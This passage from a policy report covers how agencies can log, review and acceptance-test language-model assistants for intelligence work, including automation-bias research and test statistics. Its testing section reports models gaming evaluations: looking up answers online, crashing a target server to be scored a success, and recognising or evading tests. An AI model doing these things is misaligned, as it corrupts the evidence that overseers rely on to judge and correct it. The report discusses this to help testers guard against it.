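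When an agency rents a model, the supplier holds some of the evidence, such as the exact version, the server settings and sometimes the full reasoning. Ojewale and colleagues propose that suppliers and customers use shared identifiers so that an investigator can match their records. But the investigator also needs permission to see the supplier's records. In the Medicare case, the assurance about patient records came from OpenAI's own review, although the company offered to provide supporting evidence.

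Suppliers have fair reasons to be careful about sharing their logs, which may contain other customers' data and details useful to competitors. One answer is for a trusted intermediary to inspect the logs without handing them to the agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check how the US government assesses the cyber abilities of new models. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. They could inspect suppliers' logs too, though the proposal doesn't cover this. Because they depend on government sponsors, they would be more independent of the supplier than of the agency.

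### A requirement for work that others can reconstruct

This requirement covers a complete record and a useful replay but not a true explanation, because no vendor could currently prove it had provided one. As before, the figures are illustrative.

1. For every output, the record holds the user, prompt, system instructions, model version, settings, retrieved passages, tool calls and their results, output, human edits, approvals and final use. It includes failed and blocked attempts.
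2. Reviewers who had no part in the work pick 100 past outputs at random. For at least 95, they establish the inputs, the actions, the version and the edits within one working day each, without asking the people involved.
3. Before testing, the agency lists the rules it will want to check. For every rule, reviewers can tell from the record whether the system complied.
4. Testers change, delete and reorder 100 entries in a copy of the log. The software detects every change. An office outside the team that runs the system keeps a daily fingerprint of the log.
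5. The supplier keeps each model version available for at least two years after the agency stops using it, or gives the agency the files. Testers rerun 50 past outputs 20 times each from the saved inputs and report how often the main judgement recurs.
6. The system stores any written reasoning it receives and labels it as generated text, not as a verified account of how the model reached its answer.
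7. Testers stage 20 forbidden actions at random times, including nights and weekends. In at least 19 cases, a person with authority to stop the system responds within an hour.
8. The record carries the highest classification of anything in it, and the software logs everyone who opens it. The agency sets retention periods in advance, keeps the records of a major judgement for as long as other products rely on it, and can delete personal data without breaking the log.
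9. The supplier reports any incident that affects the agency to a named duty officer within 24 hours of discovering it. Cleared auditors may inspect the supplier's records of the agency's use.

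## Does human review catch the errors?

Human reviewers miss many of a model's errors, and they may miss a larger share as the model improves and they come to trust it. This limits the usual proposal for handling all these weaknesses, which is to have a trained person check the output before anyone acts on it. In most experiments, people and models together still do better than people alone.

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, for example by repeating a summary's false claim that a submarine has sailed. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, for example when a summary leaves out a warning. Omissions are harder to catch in review because nothing on the page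 looks wrong.

The opposite tendency, ignoring good advice from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats this as a case of algorithm aversion, because the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) puts more weight on the conflicting reports the crew received.

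Testers can measure whether reviewers rely on a machine too much or too little. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of the machine's wrong answers that the person also gives, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that the person does not give. An agency needs both figures, because a reviewer who rejected every answer would show no over-reliance but would also reject all the right ones.

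### Why a better model can leave as many errors

Suppose a model writes 1,000 statements and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors leaves 15. The agency then buys a better model that gets only 20 in 1,000 wrong. If the reviewer now trusts the model and catches only 20% of its errors, 16 remain. Fewer errors reach readers than before only if the reviewer catches more than 25% of the better model's errors.

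Reviewers can also introduce errors, like the analyst who changed "may have left" to "have left" in the naval example. If e is the model's error rate, c the share of errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and w the share of right statements that the reviewer makes wrong, then:

Share wrong after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

If a reviewer catches 20% of the better model's errors but makes 0.5% of its correct statements wrong, 2.1% of all statements end up wrong, slightly more than with no review.

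The fall from 70% to 20% is only an illustration, but there is evidence that catch rates fall. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An agency would have to measure the size of the effect among its own staff.

### What happened when doctors checked a model

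Some of the most detailed evidence comes from medicine, where professionals also make important judgements from incomplete information. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then CORA, a retrieval system built on a language model, showed them its own answer with citations. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change theirs.

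Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse with help. But the published counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer. The same counts show where they went wrong:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
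| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All | | 736 | 608 |

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians ended up right in 31 of these (34%). They never reached the right answer when their own first answer had also been wrong. A reviewer who knows no more than the model about a subject is therefore weak protection, however carefully they read. The physicians also ended up wrong in 67 decisions where CORA was right, mostly because they kept a mistaken first answer. That is slightly more than the 61 decisions where they failed to correct CORA's error.

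This is a weak argument for removing the reviewer, because the questions came from public tests that the model may have seen in training. CORA running on a Llama 4 model correctly answered only 62% of open-ended questions from newer case reports. The two formats aren't directly comparable, but a physician's own knowledge would probably matter more on unfamiliar cases.

Supporting citations were a useful sign that CORA was right. Its answer was correct 93% of the time when most physician raters thought at least one citation supported it, compared with 66% when none did. But physicians who started with the right answer and saw a wrong one from CORA kept their own in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported CORA, and in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. These groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain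 part of the gap. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that a well-cited error is much harder to catch.

Other medical trials found that a person working with a model doesn't reliably outperform the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors using a model did better than with conventional resources, whether the model gave the first or second opinion, but they didn't clearly outperform the model alone.

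There is some evidence that experts resist automation bias better than other people do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had little stake in the task. All four studies that didn't find the bias tested experts on work like their own, and three other studies that did so found much weaker evidence of it. An experienced Russia analyst may therefore do fairly well when checking a summary about Russia, but may not when covering an unfamiliar country during a crisis.

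### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues describe their experiment as the first direct test of automation bias in a military population. In 2025, they gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had done the same task in 2022. The algorithm was simulated and was not a language model.

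Following wrong advice from the algorithm accounted for 3.9% of the cadets' trials and 9.0% of the civilians'. Rejecting correct advice accounted for 44.4% and 45.1%, so the cadets were less gullible but no better at using good advice. (Some of those who rejected it may just have been confident in their first answer.)

The researchers suggest that military education helped, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% right in the practice rounds, while the civilians got 52%, which is close to guessing. The difference in automation bias remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but it is based on only 20 cadet errors. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission.

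Cadets changed their answer almost twice as often when the researchers told them that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of the time against 4.6%). The researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the claim of testing was unrelated to accuracy in this experiment, although they interpret the result as a sign of well-placed trust. An agency that tells staff a system has passed its tests should expect them to check it less, so it is important that the tests were good.

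### What is known about intelligence analysts

*Yes, No, Maybe So* is a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research centre, on how analysts respond when a model expresses uncertainty. It reviews the literature and describes a planned study, which Dreslin and Baweja had not yet carried out when the report appeared in July 2025. They planned to interview analysts at four national laboratories about how they handle uncertainty now, then show them model outputs that express it in different ways. The interviews would show which ways analysts prefer, but not whether those ways reduce their mistakes. The report suggests a controlled experiment as later work.

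Dhami and colleagues found that intelligence analysts responded slightly more to probabilities expressed in words than to visual displays, but were inconsistent with both. Salimzadeh and colleagues found that people relied more on AI when tasks were complex and uncertain, but were worse at judging when to rely on it. If this holds for analysts, they will rely more on a model for the tasks where they are worse at telling whether it is right.

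### What senior officials do with AI-derived findings

An analyst's report may pass through several people before it reaches a minister, who has no time to check the sources. The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ commissioned the Alan Turing Institute to study how to communicate AI-assisted findings to such decision-makers. Hughes and colleagues interviewed 30 analysts and officials and ran an election security exercise with 16 senior officials. The exercise used made-up results from an imaginary classification system, not a language model.

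The officials scrutinised AI findings much more than other intelligence and wanted support from sources that people could interpret. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. One official said, "I know so little about AI", and didn't feel able to decide. People with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it.

The study recommends that the main report make sense to a non-technical reader, with details of the system's performance available on request. It also recommends giving analysts standard terms for describing AI's limitations and guidance on when to mention that AI was used, and offering officials a short expert briefing before high-stakes meetings. The agency that produces an assessment remains responsible for checking the AI's error rates and allowing for them in its judgement.

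The study also proposes reducing the technical measures to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then to a single rating of statistical confidence. A single rating would suit a busy minister but could hide useful information, since inaccurate and inconsistent models need different remedies. The layered approach partly solves this problem if officials ask for the details.

The exercise tested what made officials comfortable, not whether they could spot a false finding. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as they get used to AI. But familiarity isn't evidence that a system is accurate, and the officials' caution may be a last check on errors analysts have missed.

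### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Reasonably good evidence supports asking reviewers to form their own judgement before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. However, the physicians who used CORA also answered first, and they caught only about a third of its errors. Reviewers who answer first may also cling to their answer. And an analyst can't form an independent judgement without reading the evidence, which takes much of the time that the model was supposed to save. It therefore makes sense to require this step for major judgements but not for routine summaries.

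Making sources quick to open also helps, though the evidence is mixed. In the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered eight questions with help from a model, whose answers were right or wrong and came with or without explanations and clickable sources. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports that explanations in this experiment made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources were associated with less over-reliance. This seems to conflict with the CORA study, but a source can reduce over-reliance only if readers open it and see that it doesn't support the answer. A source that appears to support a wrong answer will increase over-reliance.

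The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. A link to a source should therefore open at the exact passage, and fixing a sentence should take no longer than approving it.

Showing the model's confidence takes fewer resources, but its effects are less certain. Dreslin and Baweja cite a study in which novices slowed down and relied less on the model when it showed its uncertainty. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a 400-person trial that compared a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. It concludes that warnings raise awareness more readily than they change behavior, and that making advice harder to use can reduce reliance on good and bad advice alike. Highlighting also depends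 on calibration, because reviewers will look in the wrong places if the model assigns high confidence to its errors.

The evidence for training is weaker, and a little training could backfire. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Horowitz and Kahn, gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20% chance of switching their answer after seeing the algorithm's advice. The chance rose to 25% at middle levels and fell to 16% at the highest. The study compared different people rather than measuring the effects of a course, and switching is sometimes right. Still, the results are a reason to test reviewers after training instead of assuming that an introductory briefing has made them more careful.

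An agency can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in drafts. Software changes a date, drops a "not" or removes a warning from some drafts, records whether the reviewer notices, and restores the text before release. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true rate for such errors is probably between about 60% and 79%. The planted errors have to resemble the model's own, because obvious ones would make the reviewers look better than they are. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, if Lyell and Coiera's finding about varying accuracy applies here. But it could make them suspicious of everything, so the agency should also count the correct statements they change.

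### The time it takes

Hughes and colleagues warn that checking a model's output by hand could erase the time it saves. This is their judgement and not a measured result, but the effect can be estimated for a particular task. US Transportation Command's 15-second summary replaced four to five hours of work. Suppose the summary contains 60 claims and a reviewer needs two minutes to check each against its source. Checking them all takes two hours, which still saves at least half the time but delays the summary's delivery to the commander by two hours. At five minutes per claim, checking takes five hours and saves no time.

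In an experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure increased the influence of an AI's advice on pathology professionals' final judgements. If reviewers don't have time to check every claim properly, it would be better to check only some, starting with those that would change the decision if they were wrong, than to rush through them all. Reviewers can also check a random sample of the rest to estimate the error rate, although this won't correct errors outside the sample. They also need time to look for missing evidence, which checking the written claims won't reveal.

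### Where future reviewers will come from

Junior analysts learn partly by reading raw reports and writing poor first drafts that someone corrects. Models are well suited to writing first drafts, so agencies may be tempted to give them this work. If they do, future reviewers may not have learned to write without a model, as today's reviewers did.

It is too early to know how serious this will be. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people given fluent help by a language model felt they understood a great deal while they learned the least. This is worrying for an organisation that trains people on the job, though the research doesn't show what happens over a career in intelligence. Analysts may learn more if a model frees them from transcription and sorting. Hughes and colleagues write that a lighter workload would leave analysts more time for more valuable tasks.

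An independent first judgement would also give junior analysts regular practice, which is another reason to require it despite its drawbacks. An agency could have them write a share of their reports without a model and grade those reports by the standards it already uses for human analysis. If the grades fall from year to year, the agency will know it is losing the skills its review depends on.

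## How can an agency write the requirement and test it?

Reviewers miss many errors, so an agency needs to know how often a system makes them before anyone relies on it. The Air Force intelligence staff quoted by Air University ask how to verify that a model's summaries comply with ICD 203. No general certificate exists for this, but an agency can check one system for one job by writing down what the system must do, setting the pass marks, and then running an acceptance test.

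Suppose an agency wants an assistant that answers analysts' questions from a collection of 400,000 classified reports, using a commercial model on the agency's own classified network. Its 300 analysts who follow foreign navies would ask about 100,000 questions a year. These figures, and all the staff results and pass marks below, are illustrative.

### State the task and rank the errors

The agency starts the requirement with a short statement of the task, such as "The assistant answers questions about foreign naval forces from documents that the user is allowed to open, and cites them. Analysts use the answers to find documents and write first drafts." The agency also lists forbidden uses, such as choosing targets, putting people on watch lists, or sending out an answer when nobody has read the cited documents. It can enforce part of this list in software, for example by giving the assistant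 no tool for sending messages.

A narrow task makes the test possible. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. Its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they start. The definition limits what anyone can claim from the result, so good scores on naval questions are weak evidence of how a model will do on economic ones.

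How much an agency can test depends on its access to the model. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, 2025) distinguishes models the government builds itself, models it adapts with its own data, and models it buys unchanged. It pairs the unchanged model with a single acceptance test, such as trying out a few search drones, each with an unknown model inside, before ordering many. The naval assistant is easier to test than the drones because the agency controls the surrounding software and can rerun the test whenever it likes, though it can't see the model's training data.

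The next step is to rank errors by harm. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy scores treat all failures alike, although one may spoil the formatting and another may delete a database. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026), a study of British policing, offers a useful method. It lists 15 tasks that police might give to language models and 17 risks, then traces 42 possible effects on criminal cases. For each error, it asks whether a case could go ahead when it shouldn't, or stop when it shouldn't. The harm depends on the decision that follows, and the same error can do harm in either direction. If a model adds a detail to a witness statement, a weak case may look strong enough to charge. In a strong case, the defence may spot the detail and discredit the witness.

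For the naval assistant, the ranking might look like this:

| Level | Error | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The answer reveals text that the user may not open | A foreign navy identifies an informant |
| Severe | The answer reverses or omits a warning | Nobody sends a ship that was needed |
| Serious | The cited documents don't support a main claim | A patrol ship sails for nothing |
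| Minor | The citation gives the wrong page | An analyst loses a few minutes |

The agency then turns each level into a rate. Suppose the assistant gives 100,000 answers a year, reviewers catch half of its severe errors, and the agency would tolerate ten a year reaching its readers. The assistant may then make 20 severe errors a year, a rate of 0.02%. To show a rate that low, it would have to answer about 15,000 test questions without a severe error, which is more than most agencies could write and grade. The agency therefore has to narrow the task, add a separate check for warnings, or openly accept a higher risk, and it is better to find this out before signing the contract.

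### Fix pass marks against present staff

Each property needs its own measure and minimum score. The Air Force paper summarised by Maxwell Air Force Base compares models with weighted metrics that emphasise factual reliability, robustness under pressure and ethical alignment, and finds some models more "mission fit" than others. An agency can use weighted totals to choose among products that meet every minimum, but it shouldn't use them to decide which products pass, because a high score for completeness can offset a low score for protecting secrets.

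A pass mark of 90% means little until the agency knows how its own analysts would score. It could have 20 analysts answer 20 questions each, with their current search tools and in the usual time, while the assistant answers all 400. Graders would then mark the answers without knowing whether an analyst or the assistant wrote them. The International Network says that human baselines should be statistically robust, which a baseline from a single volunteer, like the one in ConfidenceBench, can't be.

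Giving the staff and the assistant the same questions makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, out of 400 questions, both answer 312 correctly, only the assistant gets 36 right, only the staff get 20 right, and both fail on 32. The assistant scores 87% and the staff 83%, a difference of 4 points, with a 95% range of 0.4 to 7.6 points in the assistant's favour. If each had answered a different set of 400 questions, the range would run from −0.9 to 8.9 points, and the agency couldn't be confident that the assistant was better.

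There are good reasons not to base the pass mark on staff performance alone. Staff may do the job badly. An assistant that always misreads a report the same way misleads everyone who asks about it, whereas an analyst's misreading usually spoils one product. An assistant may also invent documents, which analysts rarely do. But a pass mark far above staff performance could exclude a system that would improve on current work. A reasonable compromise is to require answers about as complete as those staff produce, and to set stricter marks for errors that software can prevent or that would recur for every user. The marks should also reflect how much the system does alone. The Princeton researchers note that 90% accuracy may be good enough for a tool that assists a person but inadequate for one that acts without supervision.

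### How many questions are enough

A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent trials without a failure. If a system does complete 300 such trials without a failure, the agency can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. For other numbers of trials without a failure, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at the same confidence level.

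Failures during the test increase the number of trials needed:

| Failures seen | Trials to support a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 474 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 124 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 153 | 775 | 7,750 |

The agency must choose the number of trials and the permitted failures in advance. Suppose testers plan 300 trials, see one failure, and then add 174 more, all clean. The total, one failure in 474 trials, matches the table, but the extension gives a system that fails 1% of the time a second opportunity to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.5%. More extensions would raise it further. Repeated submissions also raise the chance: if a bad product has a 5% chance of passing each test, a vendor that may try five times has a 23% chance of getting it through.

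A small test that permits no failures can also reject good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. A buyer who wants to avoid rejecting such systems needs a larger test that permits some failures.

If a contract sets a minimum such as "at least 90% of claims have support", it should specify whether the score or the true rate must reach 90%. A score of 270 out of 300 is exactly 90%, but the system's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 93%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 90%, the system must score at least 279 out of 300, or 93%.

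Measuring calibration error takes far more answers than most people would expect. If 400 answers are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin holds only 40, and even a perfectly calibrated system would show an average error of about 0.05 by chance. That alone would reach the limit in a contract that allows 0.05. With 2,000 answers, the chance error falls to about 0.02.

### Why similar questions count for less

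All these calculations assume independent trials, meaning that knowing the result on one question doesn't help predict the result on another. Questions about the same report break this assumption. If the assistant misreads a table in a report on submarine repairs, it will probably fail every question that draws on the table. If it reads the table correctly, ten right answers may all reflect that single success.

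Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of questions by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. For 300 questions in 30 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the test is equivalent to about 81 independent questions. If the model had no failures, the test would support a failure rate below about 3.6%, not the 1% that 300 independent questions would support. Testers can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because every result is the same, so they have to estimate it from earlier tests. It is safer to write each question from a different report about a different event. The staff results have a similar weakness, since one tired analyst affects 20 answers.

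A test needs many different questions, even if each one is run many times. Running 15 questions 20 times gives 300 results but still covers only 15 questions. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a publication called NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. A clear difference between two models on the fixed set may not be good evidence that they differ on the wider population. An agency needs to know about the wider population, because its analysts will ask questions that weren't in the test.

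Asking the same question several times helps explain failures. NIST analyzed results from 22 language models using a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system together. The language models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about spotting invalid arguments. Compared with the arguments task, results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question but more from question to question. An agency could look for what the difficult tables have in common and fix it. When a system answers the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, there is less to fix and more reason to check every answer. NIST's method often gives narrower uncertainty ranges than simple averages, but it needs extra assumptions, which the agency should have a statistician check.

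### Build the hidden questions

The best source of test questions is the agency's own past requests, with names and dates changed where necessary. The test should include hard and easy questions in the proportions analysts encounter, plus some that the collection can't answer. Two analysts separately write each answer key and settle their differences before anyone sees the assistant's answer.

About 1,000 questions would be enough for the naval assistant. The vendor gets 100 for practice, the first test uses 500 (including 100 that can't be answered from the documents), and the other 400 are kept for later tests. If two analysts each spend an hour on every question, this takes 2,000 hours, or about one person's working year. For calibration, software can generate another 2,000 short questions from the dates, ship names and positions in different reports, and people can check a sample.

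The International Network suggests a different split for evaluators who are still adjusting prompts and settings, with two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% of the set for adjustments, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. It calls mixing these sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes. An acceptance test leaves most of the adjustment to the vendor, so the agency can hold back a much larger share, but the practice and final questions must still be separate.

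The answer keys must stay out of the document collection, because an assistant that searches 400,000 files would quickly find a file of answers.

Testers should begin with a few dozen practice questions to check that the software works and records everything. They then run the complete assistant on the classified network and keep every input, output and grade, along with the exact version and settings. The Princeton researchers recommend several runs per question and used five themselves. Testers should also read some of the answers in full, because they can't tell from an average score whether the assistant misunderstood an instruction.

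### What can make a good score misleading

**Questions seen in training.** A model may score well on a public test because it has seen the answers. This may partly explain why CORA, the medical system, did worse on newer case reports than on public test questions. A model with internet access can also look up answers during the test. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's records of past tests in 2025 and found that models had succeeded this way in at least 0.3% of runs on a set of hacking challenges.

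Secret reports are unlikely to be in a commercial model's training data, but some of the facts in them may be. Changing a detail in the document, as in the test for citations, shows whether the assistant's answer comes from the document or from its training data. The test questions can also leak once a vendor's engineers have seen the logs. For this reason, NIST (2026) has begun a voluntary programme that tests models on hidden data in a closed environment. An agency with classified questions can do the same on its own network.

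Errors in a test's answer key especially distort calibration scores, because a confident right answer is counted as a confident mistake. The Princeton researchers found such errors in a popular test of customer-service agents. When they removed the questions with known grading errors, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence. If 5% of the keys are wrong, it scores only about 90%, so it looks overconfident by nearly 5 points. Testers should recheck every question where several strong systems and good analysts are all marked wrong. They should also recheck some of the other questions, or they will find only the errors that lower scores.

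**A model as grader.** Because people take a long time to read thousands of answers, testers often use another model to grade them. Hirsch and colleagues found that such graders can disagree with people fairly often, and their errors don't simply cancel out. Suppose a grader passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. A system with 60% good answers then scores 65%, while one with 90% scores 87.5%. The grader overrates the weaker system and underrates the stronger one, which shrinks the gap between them from 30 points to 22.5.

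The International Network wants testers to compare the grader with human judgements on a representative sample, and mentions using that sample to correct the score. If the grader passes 88% of all answers, but on a random sample people pass 5 percentage points fewer than the grader does, the corrected score is 83%. Testers must include the sample's margin of error. The Network also warns that automatic grading can lead testers to favour whatever a machine can score easily. For the naval assistant, a model can check dates and ship names, but analysts should decide whether an answer has left out a warning.

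Models can also exploit the scoring rules. In CAISI's internal test on known software flaws, at least 4.8% of runs scored as successes because the model had crashed the target server instead of using the intended flaw. The assistant can't crash a server, but it could get full marks for coverage by copying out whole documents. A length limit would prevent this.

Vendors without clearances will want to test on unclassified stand-ins, such as news articles or invented reports. But real naval reporting has abbreviations, cautions about sources, garbled intercepts and several accounts of the same event. The think tank CNAS (2025) notes that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. The computers used for testing may also differ from those the agency will use. According to the International Network, providers can serve the same model with materially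 different capabilities, for example because they store its numbers less precisely or let it read less text at once.

Most direct comparisons of assistants' scores on stand-in and classified documents are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gap usually is. An agency can measure its own gap by having the assistant answer 100 questions on stand-ins and 100 matching questions on classified documents. Stand-ins are useful for finding faults early, but only the score on classified documents should count towards acceptance.

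**Models that recognise a test.** A model may behave differently if its input suggests it is being tested. The International Network treats this as a threat to validity and recommends reporting any case where the model mentions being tested. But a model may recognise a test without saying so, and researchers don't yet have a good way to measure how often this happens. GPT-6 Astra was able to avoid detection in some of OpenAI's tests when testers told it to. This is a reason to take the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that a model would handle naval questions differently in an acceptance test.

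To make it harder for the assistant to recognise a test, testers can send test questions from normal user accounts, mix them with real requests, and remove labels such as "evaluation". They can then grade a random sample of the assistant's answers to real requests and compare the error rate with that on the test. If the assistant does much worse on real work, it may be recognising the test, or the test questions may be easier.

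### Try it with analysts, then keep testing

An assistant can pass every test question and still make its users worse at their jobs if they stop reading the documents, so the agency needs a trial with real analysts. Forty analysts could each answer ten requests with the assistant and ten without it, in random order, over four weeks. Graders would count the errors left in the finished drafts and record the time taken. The agency would also plant known errors, as described under human review. Results from the same analyst resemble one another, so the effective sample size is closer to 40 than to 800, the total number of answers.

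Fox, in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*, reports that more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models for military medicine in a Pentagon exercise. They found hundreds of possible vulnerabilities, including demographic biases that could affect the military's healthcare system (DefenseScoop, 2025). People who know the work can find problems that nobody thought to put in a test. But the number they find depends on how many people look and how hard, so it can't be read as a failure rate. An agency needs an open search like this one as well as the controlled comparison.

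After acceptance, analysts grade a random sample of 50 answers each week. If 10% of answers normally contain some error, they should find about five with errors. Ten or more would occur by chance in only about one week in 40, so ten is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. If the error rate doubled to 20%, the alarm would go off within two weeks about 80% of the time. A sample of this size will catch a general decline but usually miss rare severe errors, which the agency must learn about from users' reports.

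Any update can change the results. The Princeton researchers compared 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025 and found that accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only marginally. They used few tests and call the findings preliminary. Claude Opus 4.6 also supported fewer of its claims than Opus 4.5 did, which gives a buyer further reason not to accept a newer version on trust.

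| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| A new model version, or new software that runs it | The full test, with new questions from the reserve |
| New instructions, search settings or filters | 200 questions on the old and new set-ups, plus any security test that the change could affect |
| A large batch of new documents | Search, access and currency tests |
| No known change | The weekly sample, and 100 fixed questions every month |

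When testers compare two versions on the same 200 questions, only the questions where the results differ help show which version is better. If the new version gets 12 questions wrong that the old one got right, and 8 right that the old one got wrong, the difference could easily be due to chance. A split of 18 to 2 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Someone should still read all the new failures, because one missed warning may matter more than eight improvements.

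The monthly questions are meant to detect unannounced changes. They gradually become less secret, so a good score on them shouldn't count as evidence for accepting a new version.

### What official guidance tells a tester to do

None of the main official documents covers this whole process for a buyer, but together they cover much of it. NIST mostly writes about measurement, the Pentagon about stages of testing, and the UK Ministry of Defence about managing risk.

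| Guidance | What a tester does | Where it helps here |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2, draft of January 2026 | Defines an aim, chooses and runs an automated test, then analyses and reports the results | The plan and the report |
| NIST AI 800-3, February 2026 | Decides whether a score describes these questions or all similar ones, and calculates its range accordingly | Sample sizes |
| International Network, July 2026 | Separates practice from final questions, checks model graders against people, records versions and reads the logs | Running the test |
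| NIST AI 200-2, draft of August 2026 | Designs an assessment for the organisation's own aims in four stages | Choosing the measures |
| Pentagon manual and guidebooks, 2024–25 | Tests the model, then the system, then representative missions | The order of the tests |
| UK JSP 936, Part 1 | Adds AI risks to the safety case and gets evidence from suppliers | Harm and supplier checks |

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that automated tests can't meet every aim, though they suit organisations short of time or expertise. The International Network's guidance is the most practical for running a test, but it only covers tests that already exist. It doesn't explain how to write new questions, interpret results, or test agents or resistance to attack. An agency with its own classified questions therefore needs help from elsewhere for some of the hardest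 parts.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) comes closer to this need because an organisation uses it to build its own assessment from "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on the qualities it cares about. Another NIST programme, ARIA, evaluates how language models perform in realistic use. It combines experts' labels with feedback from human testers, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, so ARIA is a better model for the trial with analysts than for the hidden questions.

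The Pentagon's documents divide testing by stage. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), separates tests of the model, tests of the model within a system, and operational tests, in which the complete capability performs representative missions against realistic adversaries. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, and its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set out what the department requires and guidebooks show practitioners in detail how to do it. For generative AI, CDAO also publishes a toolkit for putting its guidelines into practice, which it launched in *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes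 Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024).

The naval assistant would go through all three stages. A commercial model's public scores might help with the first but can't replace the other two. The emphasis on realistic adversaries is especially useful because an agency could otherwise test accuracy with friendly users and leave attacks to a separate security office that never sees the whole system.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* directs teams on how to apply the ministry's ethical principles when they develop or use AI. *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises the duties on quality, safety, security and suppliers, who must show where their data came from. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told parliament that bought-in AI has to meet the same standards (Pollard 2025, *Defence*). He had earlier said the directive applies to unpredictable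 systems such as language models (Pollard 2025, *Armed Forces*). For testing, a British team could use a cross-government framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, which adapts the tests to the type of AI and covers language models.

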